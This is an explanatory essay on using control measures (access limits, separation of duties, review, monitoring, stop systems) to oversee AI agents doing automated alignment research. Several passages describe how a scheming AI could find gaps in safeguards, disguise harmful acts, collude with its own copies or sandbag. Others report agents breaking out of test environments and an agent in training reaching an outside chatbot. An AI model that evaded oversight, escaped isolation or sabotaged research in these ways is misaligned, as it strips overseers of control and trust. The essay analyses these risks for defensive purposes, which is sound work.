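A company that is going to run an agent anyway should adopt almost any safeguard that lowers the risk without being too burdensome. It needs a stronger justification if the safeguard is its reason for running the agent. It should then compare the remaining risk with the realistic alternatives, including not using the agent.

Suppose an agent without safeguards had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster within a year, and safeguards reduced this to 1 in 500. The safeguards would clearly be worth having. But the company using the agent could also give it less access, use an older model, wait for better safeguards or leave the work to people. If one of these options provided most of the benefit at a much lower risk, the company should choose it, even though the safeguards cut the agent's risk tenfold. If every available option were too dangerous,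 the company should leave the work undone.

*Putting up Bumpers* argues that not using a system can also be risky, even if catastrophic misalignment is the main concern, because developers who are slow to trust early automated researchers may be less prepared to align the far more capable systems that come later. A company might add that its rivals will go ahead with fewer precautions. This could be true, but the company has an incentive to believe it.

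Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company does it, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing. A company should therefore also consider the absolute size of the residual risk.

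Safeguards also change how people use a system. If they cut the risk of each task to a tenth, and the company responds by giving its agents thirty times as much work, the total risk triples. The company has to estimate the residual risk based on how it will use the agents once it feels safe, which may be very different from how it uses them now.

It is also unclear who should decide that a residual risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model, and that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The people who make this decision often work for the company that stands to gain, while much of the harm would fall on others. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in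 a stated use, would at least give outsiders something to challenge.

### An adversary who looks for the gap

A serious objection to all three calculations is that an average miss rate is a very poor guide to how safeguards would perform against a scheming AI. Unlike a faulty pump, such an AI might search for the weakest point in the defences. If it discovered what lets 1% of harmful acts past every safeguard, it could use that route every time, and the three safeguards together would stop nothing. It would prefer one irreversible act to ten small ones. It might also make a harmful act look like the harmless ones that set off false alarms all day.

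The best reply is to estimate the worst case. In the formula, p should be the share of attacks that succeed when skilled people try as hard as they can to get past a safeguard. If they beat each of the three safeguards half the time, and a tenth of those successes came from a cause common to all three, about 14% of attacks would get through all three. That is much higher than 1.07%, but it may still be far better than having no safeguards. Even 14% could be too optimistic, because a clever attacker would look for ways to make the safeguards fail together. It is therefore better to test attacks against the whole set at once than to test each safeguard separately and multiply the results.

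Anthropic's bumpers proposal includes a test in which researchers who know every bumper in detail would build a deliberately misaligned model, designed to survive all of them and then take a simulated harmful action. If the researchers succeeded, the bumpers would need improvement. If they failed, that would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in a great many ways and they would have tried only a few. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that testing often misses flaws, especially when testers have limited access or resources.

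An AI of roughly human ability would still have to find the gap and tell real opportunities from staged ones, and each attempt to probe the defences would give the company another chance to notice. "Putting up Bumpers" (2025) argues that an early human-level system would face immense obstacles in doing all this while keeping its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal workings, but that this would change once AI systems became much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

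## What measures does control consist of?

Control consists of five kinds of measures. They limit what an agent can access, divide authority so that no single agent can complete a dangerous step, check work before it takes effect, record activity and monitor it for trouble, and let people stop an agent, undo its work and investigate. Banks, armies and power stations used all five on people and machines long before AI agents existed.

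Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to clean a dataset of ten million documents for training the next model. The agent has to remove duplicates, corrupted files and private information, then test the result by comparing a small model trained on the old version with one trained on the new version. An honest agent might delete too much, while a scheming agent might tamper with the documents to give the next model a bad habit, misreport the test, or use its access to the company's computers for something unrelated to the task.

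### Limiting what an agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers try to give each user only the access that the job requires. A hotel does the same when it gives a cleaner a key to the rooms on one floor but not to the safe. NIST, the US standards agency, includes least privilege in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security measures. The wording, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to AI agents. Least privilege is also the first of the ten principles for managing agents that Casper and Mindermann list.

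The engineer could therefore give the agent a copy of the documents, a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. The agent would have no access to the original dataset, the company's main models or the next training run, and its login would expire when the job ended. That login should also have fewer permissions than the engineer's own. Organisations already restrict people in a similar way. FedRAMP's *access control*, a page from the US government's cloud security programme, includes a NIST rule that staff with special security powers must use an ordinary account for work that doesn't require those powers.

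Tight limits slow the work down. If some of the documents are in an unusual format, the agent has to wait until somebody installs software that can read them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security for the company's research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused many research jobs and then decided one by one which could resume.

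Limits on access also don't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. An agent has to be able to change a dataset to clean it, so even a perfectly isolated agent could ruin its copy. Isolation can fail too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

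### Dividing authority

The US military normally forbids anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon. The rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to an Air Force instruction quoted in President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. In the Air Force's "no-lone zones", at least two authorised people must be present, both certified under a personnel reliability programme. US rules also require them to know the task well enough to notice an incorrect step. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* applies the rule to other crucial assets as well as nuclear explosives.

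Offices have a milder version called separation of duties. According to *AC-5*, a guide to the NIST rule by the security company UpGuard, one person should not be able to both initiate and approve a sensitive transaction. NIST adds in the text on STIG Viewer that the people who control access to a system should not also run its audits.

One agent could clean the dataset's documents while someone else chose and ran the test. Neither could put the new version into the next training run without an engineer's approval, and no agent could widen its own permissions.

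Each handover takes time, and the second party has to learn enough about the job to judge it. People will also want exceptions. The Air Force lets its staff break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. An engineer whose largest training run is failing at night may also consider this an emergency, so the company needs to decide beforehand who may skip the second approval and when.

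The main weakness of separating duties is collusion. NIST claims only that it helps reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". If both parties want the same bad outcome, requiring a second approval doesn't protect the company. An honest but hurried approver who signs without looking provides hardly more protection.

### Checking work before it takes effect

Shareholders usually wait for an outside auditor to examine a company's annual accounts before relying on them. A good auditor checks the company's bank balance with the bank rather than taking the company's word for it. Auditors usually test a sample of payments, pay special attention to large or unusual items, and offer reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty.

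The engineer could check the dataset in much the same way. Suppose the agent changed or deleted 400,000 documents, and the engineer reads 300 of those changes at random. If 1% of the changes are bad, the engineer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 40 are bad, the chance falls to about 3%. Random sampling finds widespread damage easily but will probably miss a few well-chosen changes. The engineer should therefore read every change to the most sensitive documents and sample the rest. Repeating the small-model test on a computer the agent had never used would be the equivalent of asking the bank.

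At a minute each, 300 documents take five hours to read, possibly longer than the agent needed for the whole job. The company could have another AI make the first pass, which would be much faster, but the company would then have to worry about whether it can trust that AI too.

A reviewer can catch only the errors they are able to recognise. A phone number that the agent failed to remove is easy to spot. It is much harder to see that a few thousand harmless-looking documents would together teach a model an undesirable behaviour, and judging the quality of research can be harder still.

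### Keeping records and watching for trouble

In accounting, an audit trail links each entry in the books to a receipt and to the person who made it. This works for AI agents only if each has its own identity. If five agents clean a dataset under one login, nobody can tell which of them deleted a file. NIST mentions shared accounts among those an organisation may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

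The company would record what each agent deleted, changed and ran, and would keep the records where the agents could not edit them. While the job ran, a person or a program would watch for anything that was not part of it, such as an attempt to contact an outside server. The records are useful even if nothing looks wrong at the time, because if the next model behaves strangely six months later, its developers can see which agents changed its training data.

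Monitoring uses a lot of resources. OpenAI estimated in August that it took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and people also have to deal with the false alarms. Records can also create risks. NIST points out that monitoring for unauthorised access can involve handling personal information. A complete record of the cleaning job would contain every name and address the agent had removed, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the original dataset.

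An agent can also finish a harmful act before anyone reacts to an alert, or each of its steps may look acceptable when the whole series would not. Long jobs make this worse. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that persistence gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

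### Stopping, undoing and investigating

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop system for the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself goes down. It covers data processing as well as training and evaluation, so it would apply to an agent cleaning a dataset.

But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, so OpenAI set a deadline for its most urgent alerts. If its teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because nobody has to prove that an agent is dangerous before stopping it.

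The response can still be slow. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on OpenAI's safeguards, describes how an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026 from an environment that should have had no internet access. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. That is a long suspension for one agent's conversation with a chatbot, although OpenAI could not have known at the start how far the problem went.

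If someone noticed the damage to the dataset early, the company could easily undo it by discarding the agent's copy and returning to the original. If the next model had already trained on the new version, the company might have to discard weeks of training. If private documents had left the company, it could not get them back. It would also have to find out what went wrong before giving the job to another agent, which might otherwise do the same thing.

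### What nuclear engineers add

Nuclear engineers have thought hard about how such measures should fit together. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the agency's advisory group INSAG, sets out five levels of defence:

1. Prevent abnormal operation, through cautious design and good construction.
2. Detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for.
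4. Limit severe accidents that go beyond those plans.
5. Protect the public if a significant amount of radioactive material escapes.

The nuclear levels do not match the five functions of control one for one. They follow an accident as it gets worse, while a company might use several control functions at once. Some of the nuclear rules still carry over well. The IAEA gives prevention priority because a plant becomes less predictable once it has left its normal state. It doesn't accept emergency measures as an excuse for poor design, or the presence of other layers as a reason to run a plant with one missing. By that last standard, an AI company whose logging failed overnight should stop its agents until the logs worked again, even if every other safeguard was working. Many companies would find that rule hard to keep when a deadline was close.

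Independent levels of defence may not be feasible for a few failures, such as the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. For these, the IAEA calls for several precautions in the materials, inspections and safety margins. The same approach suits protecting a model's weights from theft, because nobody can undo the theft.

The fifth level, off-site emergency response, has no real counterpart in AI control. A company can shut down its own computers, but if an agent has copied itself elsewhere, others will have to deal with it. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann made society's readiness for such failures a separate research area because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

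### Where the comparison with human staff breaks down

Two copies of one AI model can have identical faults, whereas two employees are different people even if they share the same training and employer. If one copy cleans the dataset and another approves the result, the arrangement is closer to one person signing twice than to the two-person rule. Moving the copies to separate computers doesn't help. Nuclear engineers use physical separation against hazards such as fire, but for faults in design or manufacture the IAEA recommends diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. An AI company could use a different developer's model, a simple program or a person as the second party, though all of these may understand the work less well than a second copy would.

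Human institutions also rely on people being slow. A clerk could hardly complete one fraudulent payment in 35 seconds, while an agent making 400,000 changes an hour would make almost 4,000 in that time. In most reactor accidents, staff have time to diagnose the problem and restore what has failed. An AI company can't count on having that time, so it has to automate the first response and leave the slower decisions to people. The volume of work is also a problem. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. No company could assign a human partner to each of them.

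An audit that would catch one thief in five may still deter most employees from stealing, because they fear prison, dismissal and disgrace. An AI has no career to lose and cannot go to prison. A scheming AI might act cautiously to avoid being retrained or shut down, but a company would be unwise to rely on this. A detection rate that is good enough for an accounts department may therefore be far too low for AI agents. Even the nuclear two-person rule doesn't rely on deterrence alone, since it applies to people who have already passed a screening programme, and there is no reliable equivalent of that screening for AI.

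In other ways an agent is easier to control than an employee. A company can record nearly everything an agent does, confine it to one room's worth of computers for a month, or give it the same task a hundred times to see whether it ever behaves differently, which no employee would accept. But people can't read all the results, so companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI. Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

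### OpenAI's safeguards in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of how it protects its most advanced models from training to public release. It combines four kinds of safeguard: alignment, isolation and other limits on access, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. 日本時事新聞 describes how the emphasis changes over three stages:

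| Stage | Where people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, for training, testing and experiments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for individuals and organisations | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

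A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI isolates models most strictly during research, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. Models in research have not finished their safety training, experiments can involve more agents than any public product, and training produces huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind several boundaries.

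The second stage is the most important for automated research. OpenAI's employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in the danger. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It then monitors all use, looking especially for data leaving the company. Employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must by default also use a feature that sends risky-looking actions back to them for a decision. The filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons are the same as those for public users. This partly answers the complaint GovAI's researchers made in September that internal safeguards were missing.

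OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment just as the model gains much wider access. This is understandable, because an agent that can't access the code is of little use to a programmer, and by then the company has more evidence about how the model behaves. But if the alignment tests were wrong, safety would depend on control alone, meaning the filters, the monitoring and any remaining access limits.

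Public release brings in many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI adds tests, publishes the results, and has outsiders test its most capable models. After release, it searches for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that a single conversation would not. It gives only vetted users access to some of its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and biology.

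OpenAI says it will investigate when a safeguard fails, even if no one was harmed, and will tell the public where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and if people disagree, the company's internal safety advisory group decides. Outsiders have sometimes taken part too, as when METR and Redwood Research each published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

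## Why does control suit the early stage of automated research?

Control works only against an AI that cannot defeat it, and its advocates don't expect that to last. Redwood Research, in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, accepts that control becomes infeasible once AI systems are capable enough. Its advocates recommend it for a limited window, which opens when AI can do a large share of safety research and closes when AI can get past any safeguard that a company could realistically run. The case for using that window rests on five claims:

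1. AI systems become very useful for research before they far exceed people.
2. People can still judge much of the work.
3. The systems still depend on their developer's computers.
4. The evidence about whether the systems are aligned is inconclusive.
5. The developer can use their labour to find better safety methods.

### Useful before overwhelming

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a reason to expect such a window. An AI that seized power would eventually want to build stronger AIs and would need them to share its aims, so it would face the alignment problem itself. Carlsmith therefore expects that an AI able to permanently escape human control would also be able to do alignment research as well as the best people. If so, someone will probably have a capable enough research assistant for at least a while before any disaster.

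The word "eventually" weakens this argument, because an AI could break out of a company's network with hacking skill alone and deal with its successors later, or never. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face and several other companies during tests, while the two papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues were clear rejections. The companies had left some safeguards off in those tests, so the break-ins don't show that agents could defeat a full set of safeguards. But they suggest that the skills needed to get past safeguards could arrive before the research skills that would make the risk worth taking.

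The window could also be too short to use. If it would last a year at the old pace of AI progress, it would last six months at twice that pace, which is the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. Safety research would also have to double its pace to get the same amount done.

### Judging the work

How well people can judge an AI's research depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. In some work, people only need to check whether a number improved, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but data and proofs eventually settle most disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the long-term future, people can only think and argue, at least when they need the answer.

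Much alignment research is normal science. For instance, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in other ways. Anyone with a suitable model can repeat the experiment. Such experiments run at computer speed, and many need less computing power than research on making models more capable. Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about automating this kind of research.

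He is more worried about questions such as whether a threat is realistic, or whether a set of test results makes a good argument that a model is safe. People have a poor record of settling questions like these. Even their good record in the sciences is only partly reassuring, because physicists and biologists have rarely had colleagues who sabotaged their work.

Carlsmith would start with the research that people can judge and use it to get better at judging the rest. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether some method of AI-assisted checking leads physicists from other fields, working with the model, to the right results. A method that worked would deserve more trust on questions where nobody knows the answer. This test is harder to run in philosophy, where experts often don't agree on the answer. As a partial substitute, Carlsmith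 suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI helps people find them.

### Who depends on whom

A model can't run without chips, electricity and a copy of its weights. While every copy is on the developer's computers, the developer can restrict, monitor and shut down the model. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, argues that a company must at a minimum keep the weights secure and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, doesn't scheme successfully. The weights must be secure because nobody can guarantee that whoever runs a stolen copy will use any safeguards.

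Good security takes a long time to build. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, thought two or three years was probably too short for a company to adopt every measure recommended for the highest level of security. Some of the measures that matter most when AI takes over the research may also take years to develop, so a company would have to start on them before they seemed urgent.

Developers are coming to depend on their models. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and reviews proposed changes, and OpenAI's models can reach the company's source code and internal systems. An AI that helps maintain the computers it runs on has more ways around the safeguards than one that only uses those computers. The company also has more to lose by switching the AI off, especially if staff can no longer do the work without it. A developer that wants to rely on control should therefore keep people in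 charge of at least the systems that log and stop its agents.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

More testing may not settle whether a company's agents are aligned. Even passing every audit in Anthropic's bumpers plan would show only that a model "appears, as best we can tell, to be well aligned".

Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AIs to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and if the first automated researchers came soon, they would probably resemble those models. He also notes that an AI can contribute to a long research programme while pursuing only short-term tasks, whereas scheming requires long-term goals. Although these arguments are encouraging, a company would be rash to give thousands of agents access to the next model's training because of them. Control lets the company use the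 agents for research while limiting the harm they could do if they turn out to be scheming.

Someone more cautious could say that uncertainty is a reason to wait. Safeguards might make a company comfortable running agents it would otherwise have left switched off, even though it understands them no better. Carlsmith shares some of this concern. He writes that trying to get safe alignment research from AIs that are actively scheming "should scare us", and that a company on course to do this should first look for another plan, such as holding back from building more capable AI. If it did go ahead, he would want the arrangement to last only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming in later models.

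Control is therefore easier to defend as a precaution against possible scheming than as a way to use an AI known to be scheming. A company that discovered a schemer would have much better evidence than before, and that evidence would count against continuing to use the AI.

### What the labour is for

There is some evidence that automated researchers can improve safety methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, so the agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up overall progress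 towards aligned AI.

The same agents can also make AI more capable, and progress on that work tends to be easier to measure, so companies may well automate it first. Suppose control makes a company confident enough to run ten times as many agents, and nine out of ten work on building a stronger model. The company would do more safety research than before, but it might also reach the end of the window much sooner.

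Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have commercial reasons to get better at judging AI's work, because poor judgement slows down capabilities research too. But mistakes in safety research can do more harm. A company can try again after an agent's bad idea ruins a training run, but it may not get a second attempt if the agent leaves a flaw in the argument that a dangerous model is safe.

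Control can't determine what a company uses its agents for, so Hobbhahn has to assume that company leaders are trustworthy enough to put their first highly capable automated researchers to work on safety. Outsiders could check this more easily if companies published how they divide their computing power, as Anthropic has proposed.

### The alignment MVP

Research done under control needs a more modest goal than solving alignment once and for all. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed one in 2022 and called it an alignment MVP, short for "minimum viable product". In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

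Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people work out the whole solution themselves. In the second, they build an alignment MVP, a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher, and solve the rest with its help. Building the MVP is no harder than building the aligned superintelligence, so if people could complete the first route, they could complete the second. The second might also work when the first doesn't, because people might be able to build the MVP without knowing how to align anything smarter. Hardly anyone expects human engineers to build superintelligence without AI help, so it would be odd to expect alignment researchers to align it without that help.

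An alignment MVP is also easier to keep safe than a superintelligence. It can work under safeguards, and people can compare its research with that of human experts. A superintelligence would have to be safe even if no safeguard could contain it.

The two targets might still be closer than they look. Carlsmith describes a view that any AI capable of science at the level of top humans would scheme by default, perhaps because it would start to ask itself what it really wants. If so, building an alignment MVP would first require learning to prevent scheming, which is a large part of the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence.

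It's also possible that no amount of expert-level research would be enough to align a superintelligence. Automated researchers could still help by producing evidence of this, which might persuade people not to build one. And even if the research could succeed, a company might fail by giving it too little time, staff or computing power.

### Why an alignment MVP does not mean handover

Handover is the point when people stop playing a meaningful part in assuring the safety or quality of AI research. A company could have an alignment MVP long before then. The MVP might do excellent research but still need human supervision, and Carlsmith thinks that even AI researchers significantly better than people could, in principle, still need it.

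People can supervise AI research without pausing it for each review. Carlsmith imagines AI researchers working continuously while people evaluate the results as they come in and intervene only when they find a problem. This gets riskier as reviewers fall further behind, because the AI may have built months of work on a mistake before anyone reads about it.

After a full handover, which Redwood Research calls full deference, AI would do virtually all the work of building and aligning its successors, managing threats from outside the company and making strategic decisions. The AI would have to be free of scheming and have good judgement on questions where nobody could check its answers. If it turned out to be seriously misaligned, control would no longer contain it.

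Redwood Research nevertheless expects handover to be one of the main strategies, because companies that insist on making every decision themselves will find it increasingly hard to compete. It recommends handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum ability required. It puts that minimum at about the level of top human experts. Smarter AIs would be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and AIs at the lower level might already work more than thirty times as fast as people.

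These AIs would not have to be perfect, as long as each generation made the next one wiser and better aligned. Redwood Research gives them perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as one month. That estimate assumes a good start, which is the hard part. Redwood Research also says a rushed handover would carry huge risks and gaining more time would be much better.

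A company can extend trust to AI one task at a time. It might let AI choose interpretability experiments (studies of a model's inner workings) while people still decide whether to train a stronger model. Control would cover a shrinking share of the work until, at handover, it covered almost none.

### How much time the plans allow

Hobbhahn's plan is for a company that believes AI will be able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and will not accept a delay of more than three months. He assumes no scientific breakthroughs in safety, only better versions of existing tools, none of them good enough to rely on alone. He divides the measures into two layers:

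- **Layer 1** is what he considers indispensable: keeping models' reasoning readable, monitoring, control, a better understanding of scheming, tests of whether all this works, and strong security.
- **Layer 2** would reduce the risk further: better alignment training, continued basic research, openness about safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first.

If people can read a model's reasoning and trust that it shows why the model acts as it does, Hobbhahn would use detailed monitoring as the main defence and control as the second line. Otherwise, he would rely mainly on control. He compares the plan to asking that a car at least have brakes, before anyone has thought about airbags or seat belts. He also admits that he has combined measures without strong evidence that they would fail independently, so a single cause could defeat several at once.

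In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers how much time people might be willing to make for safety work. His framework also includes a Plan E, for when hardly anyone is trying.

| Plan | Who supports the safety work | Time or resources available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
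| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | No dedicated effort to speak of |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they vary widely because he thinks much depends on political will. He would focus most effort on Plans C and D, where AI companies' leaders and staff matter most. Under Plan C, the company would use its lead to work on safety and then hand over quickly, with methods he expects might be "janky". Under Plan D, the team would try to get useful research out of the AIs and prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe.

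Hobbhahn's three months would fall near the bottom of the range for Plan C. With so little time, control would have to work almost as soon as the company needed it, because the company might not get a chance to rebuild a safeguard that failed. Under Plan A, control would have to hold for much longer. A scheming AI would have more opportunities to find a gap, but people would also have years to find it first.

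The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes in detail how a version of Plan A might go. In it, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What ends the early stage

The early stage ends for a given kind of work when people can no longer judge the results. Safeguards might still keep the AI from escaping, but the company would have to trust that the AI's research was good. This could happen with strategy and safety arguments well before it happens with code.

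Even if people were able to judge each piece of work, they could also have far too much to read. Hobbhahn hopes that AI could compress a hundred years of human safety research into less than one. If checking took only a tenth as long as doing the work, human researchers would need ten years to check it all. They could check only a sample, or have other AIs check most of it, but then safety would depend on the sampling or on those AIs.

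The most dangerous change would be an AI that finds strategies nobody has foreseen. Limits on access might still stop it, since they can block a plan that nobody anticipated. Monitoring is more likely to fail, because people have to decide in advance which behaviour should raise an alarm. OpenAI's monitoring already failed to flag the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though those agents were far from superintelligent.

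In his comments under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that control techniques probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too, though he conceded that the phrase was vague. This is compatible with Redwood Research's view that control eventually becomes infeasible. A safeguard that stopped half of a very capable AI's attempts to cause harm would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't justify running the AI.

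### Is the stage already passing?

In mathematics, people can judge an AI's results even when the AI is far more capable than they are. If it writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, people can know that the proof is sound without reading all of it. Safety research has few checks this good, because nobody can write a claim like "this model is not scheming" as a theorem and have a computer confirm it.

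People still direct much of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August. Hobbhahn forecast that by 2026 AI would reliably do eight-hour engineering tasks and sometimes produce research good enough for a top conference. Agents now often finish engineering tasks of that length, but the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned fell well short of conference standard. On this evidence, the early stage is not over for open-ended research, although stronger models have appeared since that study.

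It is closer to over for the volume of work, which Anthropic's employees already lack the time to read in full.

Containment also failed in September, when an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Monitoring caught it, so one safeguard made up for the failure of another. METR judged in June that models would find it very hard to disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring, but that may not be true of newer models.

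How close the early stage is to ending after an incident like this depends on what failed. If a model got past a filter but could not leave an isolated network, the company could repair the filter and continue carefully. If the model repeatedly escaped from environments that engineers had built specifically to hold it, the company would have reached the limit of its ability to control that model, however useful the model's research might be.

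## Can control secure good research, or only prevent disasters?

A company that uses AI agents for safety research wants to prevent dangerous acts, such as an agent copying out a model's weights, and to get honest, competent research. Control is much better suited to the first aim. How much it can help with the second depends on how well people can check the work without trusting the agents that produced it.

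### Safe conditions, bad research

Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new training method makes models more honest. The agent works on an isolated computer, a monitor watches it, and an engineer approves each large experiment. After two days it reports that the method works. Every safeguard has held, but the report could still be wrong. The agent may have made an honest mistake, or rigged the experiment without anyone noticing. It may also have thought of a much better method and kept quiet about it.

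A company can often block an act without understanding it. If a computer has no outside connection, an agent can't send the model's weights out, whatever it was planning. No similar barrier can ensure that an argument is sound. The company could get near-perfect safety by switching the agent off, but then it would get no research.

Securing good research and preventing disasters overlap when bad research is itself the danger. Shlegeris counts massive sabotage of research among the outcomes that control should prevent. But to prevent it, people must be able to tell sabotaged research from good research, which isolating the agent doesn't help them do.

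People usually judge work partly by its author. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would prove very little. A code review that catches honest bugs may also miss bugs a colleague hid on purpose. That is usually fine, because the reviewer has good reasons to trust the colleague. A company that relies on control can't count on such trust, so its check of the work has to be strong enough without it.

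Even a perfect check of finished work would not reveal that the agent had deliberately done worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Carlsmith thinks that getting good research from a scheming AI would require checks that reliably catch sabotage, methods that make the AI do its best, and restrictions on what else it might do. Most of the measures described so far, such as access limits and stop systems, provide only the restrictions.

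### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith's three kinds of research differ in how people find out whether the work is any good:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| A number that should rise (or fall) | They measure it | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | They use experiments, data and proofs | Finding out whether penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning stops it from cheating |
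| Conceptual work | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a set of test results makes a good case that a model is safe |

In the experiment in the second row, the training hid the cheating but did not remove it. Someone who only counted how often the model wrote down a bad intention would have thought the training had worked.

The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. A question can also move between categories. For years people could only argue about whether AI systems might learn to deceive their developers, but now they can run experiments on real models.

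### Proofs that need no trust

Mathematics is normal science in Carlsmith's scheme, and it has the best check available anywhere. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read in a day, yet Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it met four criteria:

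1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
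4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

None of this depends on Claude's motives. An AI that tried to pass off a false proof would have to fool every checker. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, because even a correct proof could come in a file containing malicious code.

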